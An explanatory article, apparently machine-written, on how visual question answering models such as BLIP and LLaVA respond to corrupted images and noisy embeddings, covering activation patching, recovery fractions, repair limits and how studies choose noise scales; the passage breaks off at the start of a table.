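# Robustness of Visual Question Answering Models to Image Corruption and Embedding Noise

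## What is a visual question answering model, and where can its image be corrupted?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering ordinary-language questions about an image. For example, a user supplies a photograph, asks "What color is the animal?", and gets back a word or a sentence. In 2015, Antol and colleagues released one of the most widely used VQA datasets, with about 204,000 photographs, 614,000 questions and ten human answers per question. Many early systems picked from a fixed list of frequent answers. Current work mostly uses vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text.

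Researchers corrupt images to test how reliable a model is and how much it uses the image. Real photographs can be blurred, compressed or badly lit, and a model whose answers change under these conditions is hard to rely on. If an answer stays the same after the image is destroyed, the model may have made little use of the image. Both tests work in much the same way, by comparing the model's answers on the intact and damaged images. How to interpret the comparison depends heavily on where the damage enters, so it helps to know how the model gets from pixels to an answer.

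### From a cow to the word "brown"

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its noise experiment with a photograph of a cow, a question about the cow's color and the correct answer, "brown". The experiment uses BLIP, a model that Li, Li and colleagues (2022) developed at Salesforce Research.

BLIP's image encoder divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produces one vector, called a patch embedding, for each. It adds one more vector for the image as a whole. An image 384 pixels wide and high has 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576, which gives the 577 vectors that Palit and colleagues work with. (Li and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP for question answering on 480-pixel images, which would give 901.) The patches exchange information inside the encoder, so each patch's embedding also carries some information about the patches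 around it. Adding noise to one embedding is therefore different from painting over one patch of the image.

Next comes the question. BLIP's question encoder turns the words into vectors and passes them through twelve layers, each with a step called cross-attention. For every word, the layer scores each patch embedding for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of the patch information to the word's vector:

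h_word ← h_word + Σᵢ αᵢ · V eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of patch i, αᵢ is its weight and V is a matrix the model learned in training. In this way, the vector for "color" can pick up information from the flank. A separate answer decoder then receives the enriched question vectors, but not the patch embeddings themselves. In the VQA tests of Li and colleagues, the decoder ranked 3,128 candidate answers.

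The original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), instead connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model with a single matrix W, so that H = W · Z, where Z holds the patch embeddings. The columns of H are the visual tokens. They have the same length as the language model's word vectors and sit in one sequence with the words of the question. Ordinary self-attention then lets any position draw on the positions before it, whether they hold words or image patches. Later LLaVA versions replace W with a small neural network, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes.

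BLIP's patch embeddings stay fixed while the question passes through its layers, so if an experimenter corrupts them once, all twelve layers use the same corrupted vectors. In a LLaVA-type model, every layer updates the visual tokens, so noise added before the first layer reaches later layers only after earlier ones have processed it.

Both designs are still in use. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares five models. Four of them (Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and two sizes of InternVL3) place visual tokens in the word sequence, and the fifth, Llama-3.2-Vision, uses cross-attention in 8 of its 40 layers.

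### Three places for the noise

The most obvious place to corrupt an image is in its pixels. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, uses an object detector to find the part of the image that the question is about, then blurs it. This doesn't change the question or the model's weights, and the encoder processes a picture that looks roughly like a photograph with something out of focus. But if the answer changes, the experimenter can't tell from the answer alone whether the encoder failed to extract the evidence or the language part failed to use it.

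Palit and colleagues instead corrupt the encoder's output, applying noise to all 577 embeddings after the encoder has processed the original photograph. The photograph, encoder and question are unchanged, so any change in the answer must arise in the text layers. But those layers may then receive vectors that no photograph could produce.

The last place is the visual tokens, after the conversion. Liu, Zhong and colleagues add noise to all of them as they enter the language model, which also leaves the conversion step intact. BLIP has no separate place of this kind, because its cross-attention takes patch embeddings directly. In LLaVA-type models, noise can be added before or after the conversion, but the two are not equivalent. If the conversion is a single matrix W, then W(z + ε) = Wz + Wε, so noise that was equally strong in every direction before the conversion is generally stronger in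 some directions than in others afterward. If a small network replaces W, the equation no longer holds.

Experimenters also differ in how they apply the noise to each number e in an embedding:

- additive: e′ = e + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ
- multiplicative: e′ = e · ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ν

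Liu, Zhong and colleagues use additive noise, while Palit and colleagues use multiplicative noise. Suppose an embedding contains the numbers 0.1 and 2. Additive noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves both by about 0.5, which is five times the first number but only a quarter of the second. Multiplicative noise with ν = 0.5 typically moves the first by 0.05 and the second by 1, and it leaves any zero unchanged. As ν grows, more of the factors are negative and reverse the sign of the numbers they multiply; at ν = 1, about one factor in six is negative. A σ of 0.5 and a ν of 0.5 are therefore different amounts of noise, so readers can't compare noise levels across studies by comparing σ with ν.

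Neither recipe depends on the model. This distinguishes random corruption from an adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker searches for the small change that does the most damage to one particular model, often by following its gradients. Random noise tests typical behavior rather than the worst case, so answers that stay the same under a thousand random draws can still change under an attack.

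Random or routine changes can still cause failures. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash frequently failed after shifts of only a few pixels. Some corruptions fit neither category well. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tests images with text such as "Answer is X" printed on them. The text is not optimized against a specific model, but the paper interprets its effect as an injected instruction rather than a failure of vision.

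### What counts as a changed answer

The crudest measure is the accuracy drop, which is the share of correct answers on clean images minus the share on corrupted ones. It requires an answer key, and the key's format can affect which answers count as correct. BLIP tends to give numbers as digits, while the COCO-QA dataset spells them out, which largely explains why Palit and colleagues measured only 3.27 percent accuracy on counting questions.

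*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) defines an answer flip as a change from the model's own answer on the clean image, so detecting one doesn't require an answer key. The paper first maps both outputs into the task's answer format, so that "2" and "two" need not count as different. The flip rate is the fraction of clean and corrupted pairs in which the answer differs.

The two measures can disagree a lot, because corruption also corrects some wrong answers. When Wani and colleagues shifted images sideways or vertically, 694 answers from a small Qwen3-VL model went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right. Correctness changed for 1,312 answers, but the net loss was only 76, so accuracy alone would make the model look almost unaffected.

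Flips have a blind spot of their own, since they register only the top answer. Here are invented probabilities for two cows, both of them brown:

| Run | brown | black | white | gray | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow A, clean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | brown |
| Cow A, corrupted | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | brown |
| Cow B, clean | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.01 | brown |
| Cow B, corrupted | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.01 | black |

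Cow A lost more than half of the probability of its correct answer and produced no flip. Cow B barely moved, and flipped.

Two finer measures detect this. One tracks the correct answer alone, using either its probability, which falls from 0.90 to 0.40 for cow A, or the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so for brown against black it shrinks from 2.71 to 0.13 for cow A.

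The other measure compares the whole distributions. Zhang uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over all possible answers a:

KL = Σₐ p_clean(a) · ln( p_clean(a) / p_corrupted(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. It is about 0.55 for cow A and about 0.0002 for cow B. Zhang calls a sample insensitive when the divergence stays below 0.05, so cow B would count as insensitive even though its top token changed. Among 83 samples that Zhang flagged as insensitive for Qwen3-VL-8B, the top token still changed in 2.4 percent.

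Studies also differ in which distribution they use. Zhang uses the model's next-token probabilities over the full vocabulary, while Wani and colleagues score only the answer options given in the question.

### Answers that don't need the image

A model can answer a question about a picture without using the picture. Its language prior is the answer it would give from the question and its training alone. For example, in the leg-counting test in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), one model answered "4 legs" for 99.43 percent of images of animals with five legs.

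This complicates every corruption experiment. If a model has learned that cows are mostly brown, noise can wipe out the cow and leave "brown" standing. Nor does accuracy have to fall to zero once the image is gone. It falls to the level that guessing from the text can reach, which the experiments in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) measure by withholding the image. (The difference between accuracy with clean images and accuracy with none is the visual gain.)

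The problem is older than current models. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that a program could answer many questions in the original VQA dataset without seeing the image. "Tennis" was correct for 41 percent of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" was correct for 87 percent of those that began "Do you see a". This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

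To fix this, the answers had to be balanced for each question separately, not just across the dataset. "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98 percent of the time and "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69 percent of the time, so the overall counts of yes and no could be equal while the wording still predicted the answer. To build VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers 24 similar images for each question and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A program that uses only the text gives the same answer for the original image and the chosen one, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

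Balancing lowered the score of a text-only baseline trained on the old data from 48.21 percent on the old test images to 41.40 percent on the balanced ones, and that of the 2016 VQA challenge winner from 60.36 to 54.22 percent. VQA v2 weakens the language prior but doesn't remove it, because the balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable image (a banana that isn't yellow, for instance) for 22 percent of the questions, and in about 9 percent the new image had the same majority answer as the original.

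### Restoring the answer piece by piece

Activation patching uses corruption to find which parts of a model carry the information behind an answer. It takes three runs. In the clean run, the model receives the intact image and the experimenter stores its internal states. In the corrupted run, the image or its embeddings are corrupted, and the correct answer loses probability. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but the experimenter replaces one internal state, such as one word's vector at one layer, with the stored clean one, and the remaining layers compute from it. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting gain directly, as a difference in probability or in logits. Palit and colleagues divide the gain in probability by the total loss, which gives the recovery fraction, (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted). If one patch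 raises the probability of "brown" for cow A from 0.40 to 0.65, it recovers half of the lost probability. For cow B the denominator is only 0.01, so a gain of one percentage point would count as full recovery. The fraction therefore means little unless the corruption has substantially lowered the correct answer's probability.

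## How does noise on patch embeddings change the answer?

Palit and colleagues introduced the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model at a computer vision workshop in October 2023. They adapted the method from research on text-only language models, in which researchers add noise to the words that name a sentence's subject and then look for the internal states that restore the lost fact. Their version, for the model BLIP, adds noise to the image and leaves the words intact.

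The questions came from COCO-QA, whose answers are all single words. BLIP answered 80.23 percent of the color questions correctly but only 26.30 percent of the location questions, partly because it phrases locations differently from the answer key. Palit and colleagues kept only the color questions because they wanted to explain a task BLIP does well. Color is also relatively easy to identify despite noise, since an area such as a cow's flank covers many patches. The results may therefore not carry over to questions about small details.

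### Restoring one state at a time

BLIP splits the question "What is the color of the animal" into nine tokens, seven for the words and two that mark the beginning and end. The question encoder has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, so it produces 9 × 12 = 108 states. Palit and colleagues corrupted all 577 embeddings and patched each state in turn, then did the same in the answer decoder. They scored each state by its recovery fraction, the regained probability divided by the lost probability.

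Palit and colleagues expected values between 0 and 1, but nothing in the formula guarantees this. In the first row of these invented numbers, the corruption lowers the probability of "brown" by 0.70 and the patch regains 0.35. In the other rows, the corruption barely affects the answer:

| Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
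| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | −1 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | −1 |

A change of 0.01 in the patched probability moves the fraction by about 0.014 in the first row and by 0.5 in the second. In the last row, the corruption raised the probability of the correct answer, so a patch that raises it further gets a negative score. *Where To Look?* (2026), which applies the same fraction to scores for how well an image matches a text, also warns that a patch can push the fraction outside the range from 0 to 1.

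Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily help. If 199 questions have a fraction of 0.1 and one has a fraction of −100, the average is −0.4. A fraction of −100 can come from a denominator of just 0.001 and a patch that lowers the probability by 0.1.

### The sweep from 0.1 to 30

To choose the noise level ν, Palit and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs for each, and averaged the recovery fraction over all layers and tokens. The average fell as ν grew, flattened at very large values and was negative for a few values of ν. They chose ν = 5, reasoning that restoration would be trivial with much less noise and impossible with much more.

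This curve plots average recovery after patching, so it doesn't show how many answers were wrong at ν = 5, or at what ν the model stopped calling the cow brown. A falling curve means that restoring one clean state recovers a smaller share of the loss caused by the noise. The average can also hide large effects in a few states. If restoring any one of the nine states in the last encoder layer recovered 30 percent of the loss, and restoring any of the other 99 states recovered nothing, the average would be only 0.025.

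The curve is especially hard to interpret at weak noise. At ν = 0 the formula gives 0/0, although Palit and colleagues left that point out on the grounds that the fraction would be 1. Very weak noise changes the probability of the correct answer only slightly and is about as likely to raise it as to lower it, so the denominator is tiny and can have either sign.

Raw probabilities are easier to interpret. Arora (2023), in *Intervening on Vision-Language Models*, a tutorial by one of the paper's co-authors, repeats the experiment in a modified form on the photograph from one of the paper's two worked examples. The tutorial adds noise rather than multiplying by it, and it does so at nine positions, which match the question's tokens rather than the 577 patches. Without noise, BLIP gives "brown" a probability of 88.94 percent. These are the average probabilities with noise, after restoring one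 state:

| Noise level | Average probability of "brown" after patching |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.95% |
| 0.5 | 59.44% |
| 1 | 11.18% |
| 2 | 5.78% |
| 5 | 4.00% |
| 10 | 5.99% |
| 20 | 4.40% |

Almost all of the drop happens between noise levels of 0.1 and 1. After that, more noise makes little difference. The small rise at 10 is probably chance, because when Arora repeated the run ten times at a noise level of 1, the averages ranged from 7.5 to 9.8 percent. Palit and colleagues were puzzled that their curve didn't fall steadily. Such random variation may partly explain this, and so may the unstable denominators.

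### Why only the last layers?

At ν = 5, only the last layer of the question encoder, layer 11, had much effect on the answer for any token. In the answer decoder, most of the effect came from layers 9 to 11. Arora got a similar pattern in the encoder-sized grid of states despite the different noise. Averaged over ten runs, restoring a state at layer 0 left "brown" at around 0.4 to 2.5 percent for the first five positions, while restoring one at layer 11 raised it to between 14 and 23 percent for several positions.

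Palit and colleagues give two possible explanations. BLIP may process the image and the question independently until the final layer, in which case the image is irrelevant to the earlier layers. Or the earlier layers may contribute weakly, with the final layers overriding them.

BLIP's design makes the second reading hard to rule out, because every encoder layer draws on the same corrupted embeddings. If the experimenter restores the clean vector for "color" at layer 3, layers 4 to 11 each add corrupted image information to it, and self-attention mixes in the other eight tokens, which are still corrupted. Recovery at layer 3 could therefore be close to zero even if that layer had extracted the cow's color perfectly. A state restored at layer 11 avoids this because it goes straight to the decoder.

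The decoder has a similar problem, since each of its layers draws on the corrupted question vectors. The model computes the answer from the last state alone, so restoring that state necessarily recovers the original answer.

A cleaner test would corrupt the embeddings for one layer's cross-attention at a time. If noise at layer 3 alone changed the answer, layer 3 would have to be using the image. Palit and colleagues didn't run this test, though they suggested restoring several states at once. Their result mainly shows that clean information restored to a single token is lost in the later layers, but not when BLIP first uses the image.

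### One random number or 443,136?

It's also unclear what the noise was. Palit and colleagues write of "adding noise", but they describe sampling "a single instance of noise" ε from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ν, then multiplying each patch's embedding by it. Taken literally, this means ε is one number that multiplies every embedding in the image. But an "instance" could also be a full set of draws, with a separate factor for each of the 768 numbers in each of the 577 embeddings, 443,136 in all. They also write the corrupted embeddings as E* = νE, which has no randomness and is presumably shorthand.

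These are very different interventions. If ε is one number, it changes each embedding's length but keeps its direction, or reverses the direction when ε is negative. At ν = 5, ε is negative in about 42 percent of draws. The cross-attention weights are normally proportional to exp(sᵢ), where sᵢ is the relevance score of patch i. With the noise, they are proportional to exp(ε · sᵢ). Two patches with scores of 2 and 1 normally get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With ε = 4, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02, so attention narrows to the favored patch, and what that patch contributes is four times as large. With ε = −4, the weights become 0.02 and 0.98, and the contribution changes sign.

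The single number would also make the damage vary widely from run to run. About 8 percent of draws at ν = 5 fall between 0.5 and 1.5, which leaves the embeddings fairly close to the originals. With ten runs on each of 200 questions, that is about 160 mild corruptions, any of which could produce a tiny denominator. This might explain some of the negative averages.

Independent factors would badly corrupt the embeddings in nearly every run at ν = 5. The cosine similarity between a clean embedding and its noisy version would be roughly 1/√(1 + ν²), or about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Each patch would also be distorted differently, so the relationships between patches would largely disappear. Under this reading, the experiment removes most of the image's content, whereas under the other it mostly tests how well BLIP handles embeddings that are too large or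 point backward.

Arora calls the tutorial a "full port" of the original code, and it draws independent noise for every number. But it adds noise with mean 0, at different positions from those the paper describes, so it doesn't establish which intervention ν = 5 refers to. Anyone reusing that value in another experiment would need to decide this first.

### Newer models need larger patches

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) reports adding Gaussian noise to the visual tokens in LLaVA-type models and to the part of the question that constrains the answer. Restoring clean states produced no notable recovery, even with a window of ten layers. A modified version of the method found influential states in the early layers with a window of one layer, so the earlier null result was due to the procedure.

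One possible reason is that a single token holds too little of the picture. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests nine models on conflicts between an image and the model's prior. Patching only the last token, as is common in text-only models, didn't work. The paper's explanation is that visual information is spread over many image tokens. Replacing the states at every position shifted 60 to 84 percent of the outputs from the visual answer to the one that matched the prior. These experiments swap in states from another run rather than removing noise, but they suggest that low recovery from one token is weak evidence that a layer doesn't matter.

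### Noise on every visual token

Liu, Zhong and colleagues restore a larger unit: the output of a whole attention step or of the small feed-forward network that follows it. They study object hallucination, in which a model reports something that isn't in the picture. Their yes/no questions come from the adversarial part of the POPE benchmark, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown.

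The researchers added noise with three times the standard deviation of the clean visual tokens to the tokens of 1,000 samples per model. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent in all five models, which is chance for a yes/no question. This doesn't show that the models became unsure, because a model that always answered "yes" would also score 50 percent on a balanced set. They then restored one component at a time and measured the change in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. Measuring the change directly avoids dividing by a small loss on each sample, although they normalized the effects when comparing groups of samples.

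Between 26 and 48 components per model had clearly different effects on correct and hallucinated answers. Liu, Zhong and colleagues call those with larger effects on correct answers the grounding pathway and the rest the hallucination pathway. Grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and hallucination components were mostly in the early layers and near both ends of the network. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the strongest grounding component was one of the cross-attention layers through which the image enters the model, which is some reassurance that the method identifies components that ground answers in the image.

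The effects of restoring grounding components were positive 61 to 83 percent of the time when the models answered correctly, but only 21 to 33 percent of the time when they hallucinated. Liu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that on the hallucinated samples, the grounding components have come to carry the model's non-visual answer.

But much of this reversal would happen even if the components did nothing unusual on hallucinated samples. Restoring clean states tends to pull the model toward its clean answer, which is wrong on those samples, so the same components would score negatively. The experiment shows that these components help carry the model's answer, right or wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that their content changed from visual evidence to a language prior.

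The components also overlap heavily. On average, restoring a whole pathway had only 32 percent of the effect obtained by adding up the sizes of its components' individual effects. The scores in a map of recoveries therefore can't be added together as if each component contributed independently to the answer.

The best evidence that the pathways matter comes from an experiment without noise. Scaling down the hallucination components reduced hallucinations by 40 to 76 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down the same number of random components tended to increase hallucinations slightly, and switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance. The smallest reduction was in LLaVA, from 5.0 to 3.0 percent on a test set of 400, or at most eight answers. The LLaVA result also required suppressing only the ten strongest components, because suppressing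 all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points.

The same intervention also reduced some other errors on AMBER, a second hallucination benchmark. Errors about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47 percent in three of the five models, but errors about attributes, the category that includes color, fell meaningfully in only two. A pathway found with questions about whether an object is present may therefore do little to explain why a model gets the color of a cow wrong.

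### Noise on the photograph

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added Gaussian noise to every pixel of the image instead. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about the presence of objects that appeared in 500 selected COCO photographs, and tracked the probability of "yes" with the same recovery fraction.

Li, Ye and colleagues divided the tokens into seven groups, including the visual tokens that cover the object, the words that name it and the last token of the prompt. For each group and layer, they restored the attention output, the feed-forward output or the full hidden state. Restoring the last token's attention output in the middle layers had a particularly strong effect. When they restored the full hidden state, the visual tokens mattered most in roughly layers 0 to 10 and the last token in layers 18 to 31.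 They infer that the middle layers gather information about the object from the picture and the question into the last token, which the model uses to produce its answer.

This result fits poorly with the failure of last-token patching in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, but the two needn't conflict, because patching the last token can only help at layers where the relevant information has already reached it. The yes/no design is a bigger concern. The objects were always present, so "yes" was always correct, and a patch that only made the model more inclined to say "yes" would look like recovered vision. Questions about absent objects would help distinguish recovered vision from a bias toward "yes".

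### The layer where repair stops

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, ask how late in the language model clean image states can still restore the correct answer. They blur, darken or add noise to the picture, aiming for an accuracy drop of about 15 percentage points, and keep only the images that the model got right when clean and wrong when degraded. Patching in the clean states counts as a repair only if the correct answer returns. Because every case starts with a failure, this method avoids the unstable recovery fraction, but it leaves out answers that corruption weakened without changing.

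At each tested layer, they restored either all the image tokens or all the text tokens that follow them. On MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, restoring the image tokens at the first tested layer repaired 92 to 100 percent of the failures, while restoring the text tokens repaired 1 to 3 percent. At the last tested layer, restoring the image tokens repaired 0 to 2 percent, while restoring the text tokens repaired 99 to 100 percent. The information needed for the answer had moved from the image positions to the text positions.

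Bhutani and colleagues define the repair limit as the layer at which image restoration falls below half of its initial success rate. The values below come from interpolating between layers:

| Model | Layers in the language model | Text restoration reaches half | Image restoration falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
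| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |

Between the two crossings, clean states from either the image or the text positions are often enough to repair the answer, so the answer can't always be assigned to a single place. In InternVL3.5, for example, either set could supply the answer for about three layers.

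The text results also help explain BLIP's late-layer pattern. Palit and colleagues patched only text states, and restoring text states early does almost nothing in these newer models either. But LLaVA's text states become sufficient about a quarter of the way through the network, rather than in the final layer. BLIP's repeated cross-attention and restoring only one token at a time could both account for the difference.

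For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the repair limit also qualifies a finding by Li, Ye and colleagues, who saw attention to the object's tokens rise sharply around layer 15. In the MMBench experiment, restoring the image tokens had mostly stopped repairing answers by that layer. The questions differ, so the layer numbers needn't match exactly, but a model can apparently attend heavily to the image after the answer has stopped depending on it.

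The information needed for a repair is spread across the image tokens, but unevenly. In the four models with a vision encoder that Bhutani and colleagues tested for this, restoring 12 to 23 well-chosen encoder tokens achieved half as many repairs as restoring all of them. Restoring tokens in random order took roughly four to fifteen times as many tokens to achieve the same number of repairs. The researchers chose the tokens by multiplying each one's change under corruption by the gradient, which estimates how strongly that change affects the clean-image answer.

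The repair limit can also be predicted without corrupted photographs. Bhutani and colleagues replaced the image states of a clean run with those of a plain gray image, one layer at a time, and noted the layer at which half of the image-dependent answers survived. They estimated the usual gap between this layer and the repair limit on six models, then used it to predict the seventh model's limit with an average error of 1.53 layers. Assuming that every model has its limit at the same relative depth gave an error of 3.65 layers.

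In five of the models, a simple classifier trained on the internal states could still predict the answer category after the repair limit, at layers where restoring the image tokens no longer changed the answer. Being able to decode the color of the cow from a model's visual tokens therefore doesn't show that the model is still using those tokens to answer.

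## How is the noise scale chosen?

When Palit and colleagues chose ν for BLIP, they reasoned that too little noise makes restoration trivial and too much makes it impossible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that results from Gaussian corruption are highly sensitive to the noise level, citing a 2023 finding that slightly less noise than usual can let the model recover the correct answer.

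The right amount of noise also differs between models, because the effect of a given σ depends on how large the numbers in the embeddings are. *LatentLens* (2026) compares vectors by their norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Visual tokens often had norms 10 to 100 times those of text tokens. The embeddings were also about 100 times smaller in a model built on the language model OLMo-7B than in models built on LLaMA3-8B or Qwen2-7B. A σ that destroys the image information in one of these models could have a negligible effect in another.

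Researchers have chosen the noise scale σ by inspecting results across a range of values, taking three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, increasing the noise until accuracy falls to chance, or aiming for a fixed similarity between clean and noisy embeddings. These rules are easier to compare when they are all expressed as similarities.

### From σ to similarity

Let e be an embedding with d entries and length n. Add independent noise to each entry, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and call the noise vector ε. The cosine similarity between the clean and noisy embeddings is

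cos(e, e + ε) = (n² + e·ε) / (n · √(n² + 2 e·ε + |ε|²))

When d is large, two things simplify this. The squared length of the noise, |ε|², is a sum of d terms that average σ² each, so it is close to σ²d. The product e·ε averages zero and is typically about σn, which is small compared with the other terms at the noise levels considered here. Dropping it gives

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + σ²d / n²)

So the similarity depends only on the length of the noise, σ√d, relative to the length of the embedding, n. A cosine of 0.5 requires σ²d/n² = 3, or σ ≈ 1.73 · n/√d.

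If d = 4096, then √d = 64, and an embedding of length 64 needs a σ of about 1.73, while one of length 1 needs about 0.027. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) reports that the longest word embeddings in Qwen2-7B have a length of about 1. Using 1.73 on the short embedding would give a cosine of about 0.009, leaving almost nothing of the original direction, while using 0.027 on the long one would give a cosine of 0.9996.

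The quantity n/√d is the root-mean-square size of the entries, or roughly the size of a typical entry. A cosine of 0.5 therefore requires noise about 1.73 times that size.

Multiplicative noise scales with the embedding's length. If each entry gets its own random factor, BLIP's ν of 5 gives a cosine of about 0.2 between the clean and noisy embeddings, whatever their length. This is more noise than either of the two numerical rules below would give.

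### Three standard deviations

The most common numerical rule comes from research on text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's words, here "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of word embeddings sampled from a body of text. On 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten random draws of noise each, this lowered the average probability of the correct word from 27.0 to 8.47 percent.

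Meng and colleagues used a factor of three because it worked in practice. When they used one standard deviation instead, the probability fell so little that they could hardly tell which states restored it. For two other models, GPT-NeoX and GPT-J, they set the noise to 0.03 and 0.025 to match the size of the embeddings.

If the entries of an embedding have a mean of zero, their standard deviation equals their root-mean-square size. Noise of three standard deviations then gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + 9), or about 0.32. A cosine of 0.5 requires much less noise, so the two rules aren't equivalent. If the mean isn't zero, the three-standard-deviation rule gives a higher cosine, such as about 0.43 when the mean is as large as the standard deviation.

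Studies also differ in which embeddings they use to compute the standard deviation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates it once per model from the subject's tokens. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the whole embedding matrix, so rare and common words count equally. In the hallucination experiments described earlier, Liu, Zhong and colleagues computed it separately for each image from its visual tokens, so images with larger embeddings got more noise. All three methods can be described as "three standard deviations", but they can produce different values of σ in the same model.

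Copying the number instead of the procedure is even riskier. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) follows Meng and colleagues and gives a single σ of 0.3, although its patching experiments cover the Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia model families. This σ is twelve times the value that Meng and colleagues used for GPT-J. A single σ can equal three standard deviations of the embeddings in several models only if those embeddings have the same spread.

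Even a correctly computed σ doesn't fully determine the damage. Meng and colleagues also drew noise with the same mean and covariance as real word embeddings. This noise should have about the same total variance as the one-standard-deviation noise, which was too weak, yet it lowered the correct word's probability enough for tracing. One likely reason is that it is concentrated in the directions in which real words differ, while ordinary noise is spread evenly over all directions, including ones the model may barely use. Its nonzero mean may also have contributed.

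### Adding noise until the answers fail

Researchers can also choose σ by its effect on the answers. Liu, Zhong and colleagues used chance accuracy to check their three-standard-deviation noise, but it can also be used to set σ, by increasing σ until the model does no better than guessing. This directly tests whether the corrupted run removes the evidence behind the answer, as it is meant to.

Choosing a σ that reduces accuracy to chance is useful only if the experimenter takes the smallest such σ. Once accuracy reaches chance, more noise can't lower it much further, so a σ ten times too large would also reduce accuracy to chance. Chance accuracy is 50 percent for balanced yes/no questions and 25 percent for four equally likely options. Open-ended questions have no such figure, and the accuracy without an image is a better target.

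Aiming for a partial loss of accuracy avoids the floor effect. Bhutani and colleagues did this for pixel corruption, choosing the mildest setting that lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on a sample of 200 questions. On the full data, 47 of the 57 combinations of model, benchmark and corruption passed their test for a sufficient drop. The test allowed for sampling error and set no upper limit on the drop, so the passing combinations didn't all lose exactly 15 points. Two models that lose the same number of points may also lose them on different questions.

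Setting σ by accuracy also limits the conclusions an experimenter can draw. If a model makes little use of the image, the experimenter will keep adding noise until the model fails anyway, perhaps because the enormous vectors disrupt its processing of the question. The drop in accuracy is then not evidence that the model relies on the image, because the experimenter chose the noise to cause that drop. The σ needed to cause it may be informative, but only after correcting for the length of the embeddings.

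The BLIP sweep also used the model's behavior, but Palit and colleagues picked a value from the curve by judgment instead of setting a target. A sweep gives readers much more information than a single value. But as a way to choose the noise scale, it holds nothing constant between models, and two researchers could choose different values from the same curve.

### The same similarity in every model

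In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched 25 models for an early attention pathway that carries visual content and contributes to hallucinated objects. They needed comparable noise across the models, whose embedding lengths vary more than tenfold. Many of these models use vector quantization, which replaces each patch embedding with the nearest entry in a learned codebook.

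Each model's noise scale σ is the value on a logarithmic grid for which the average cosine similarity between each clean visual token and its noisy version is closest to 0.5. The average is taken over the tokens of a sample of images from POPE. Choosing σ this way doesn't require the model's answers or an answer key.

That is an advantage for this group of models because accuracy can't be used to calibrate some of them. On clean POPE images, Chameleon was right 50.2 percent of the time and Lumina-mGPT 49.9 percent, both at chance level.

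The table lists some of the chosen values. The last column gives the ratio σ√d/n, calculated from the achieved cosine using the formula above. The target cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1.7.

| Model | How the image enters the language model | σ | Cosine achieved | Noise length / embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
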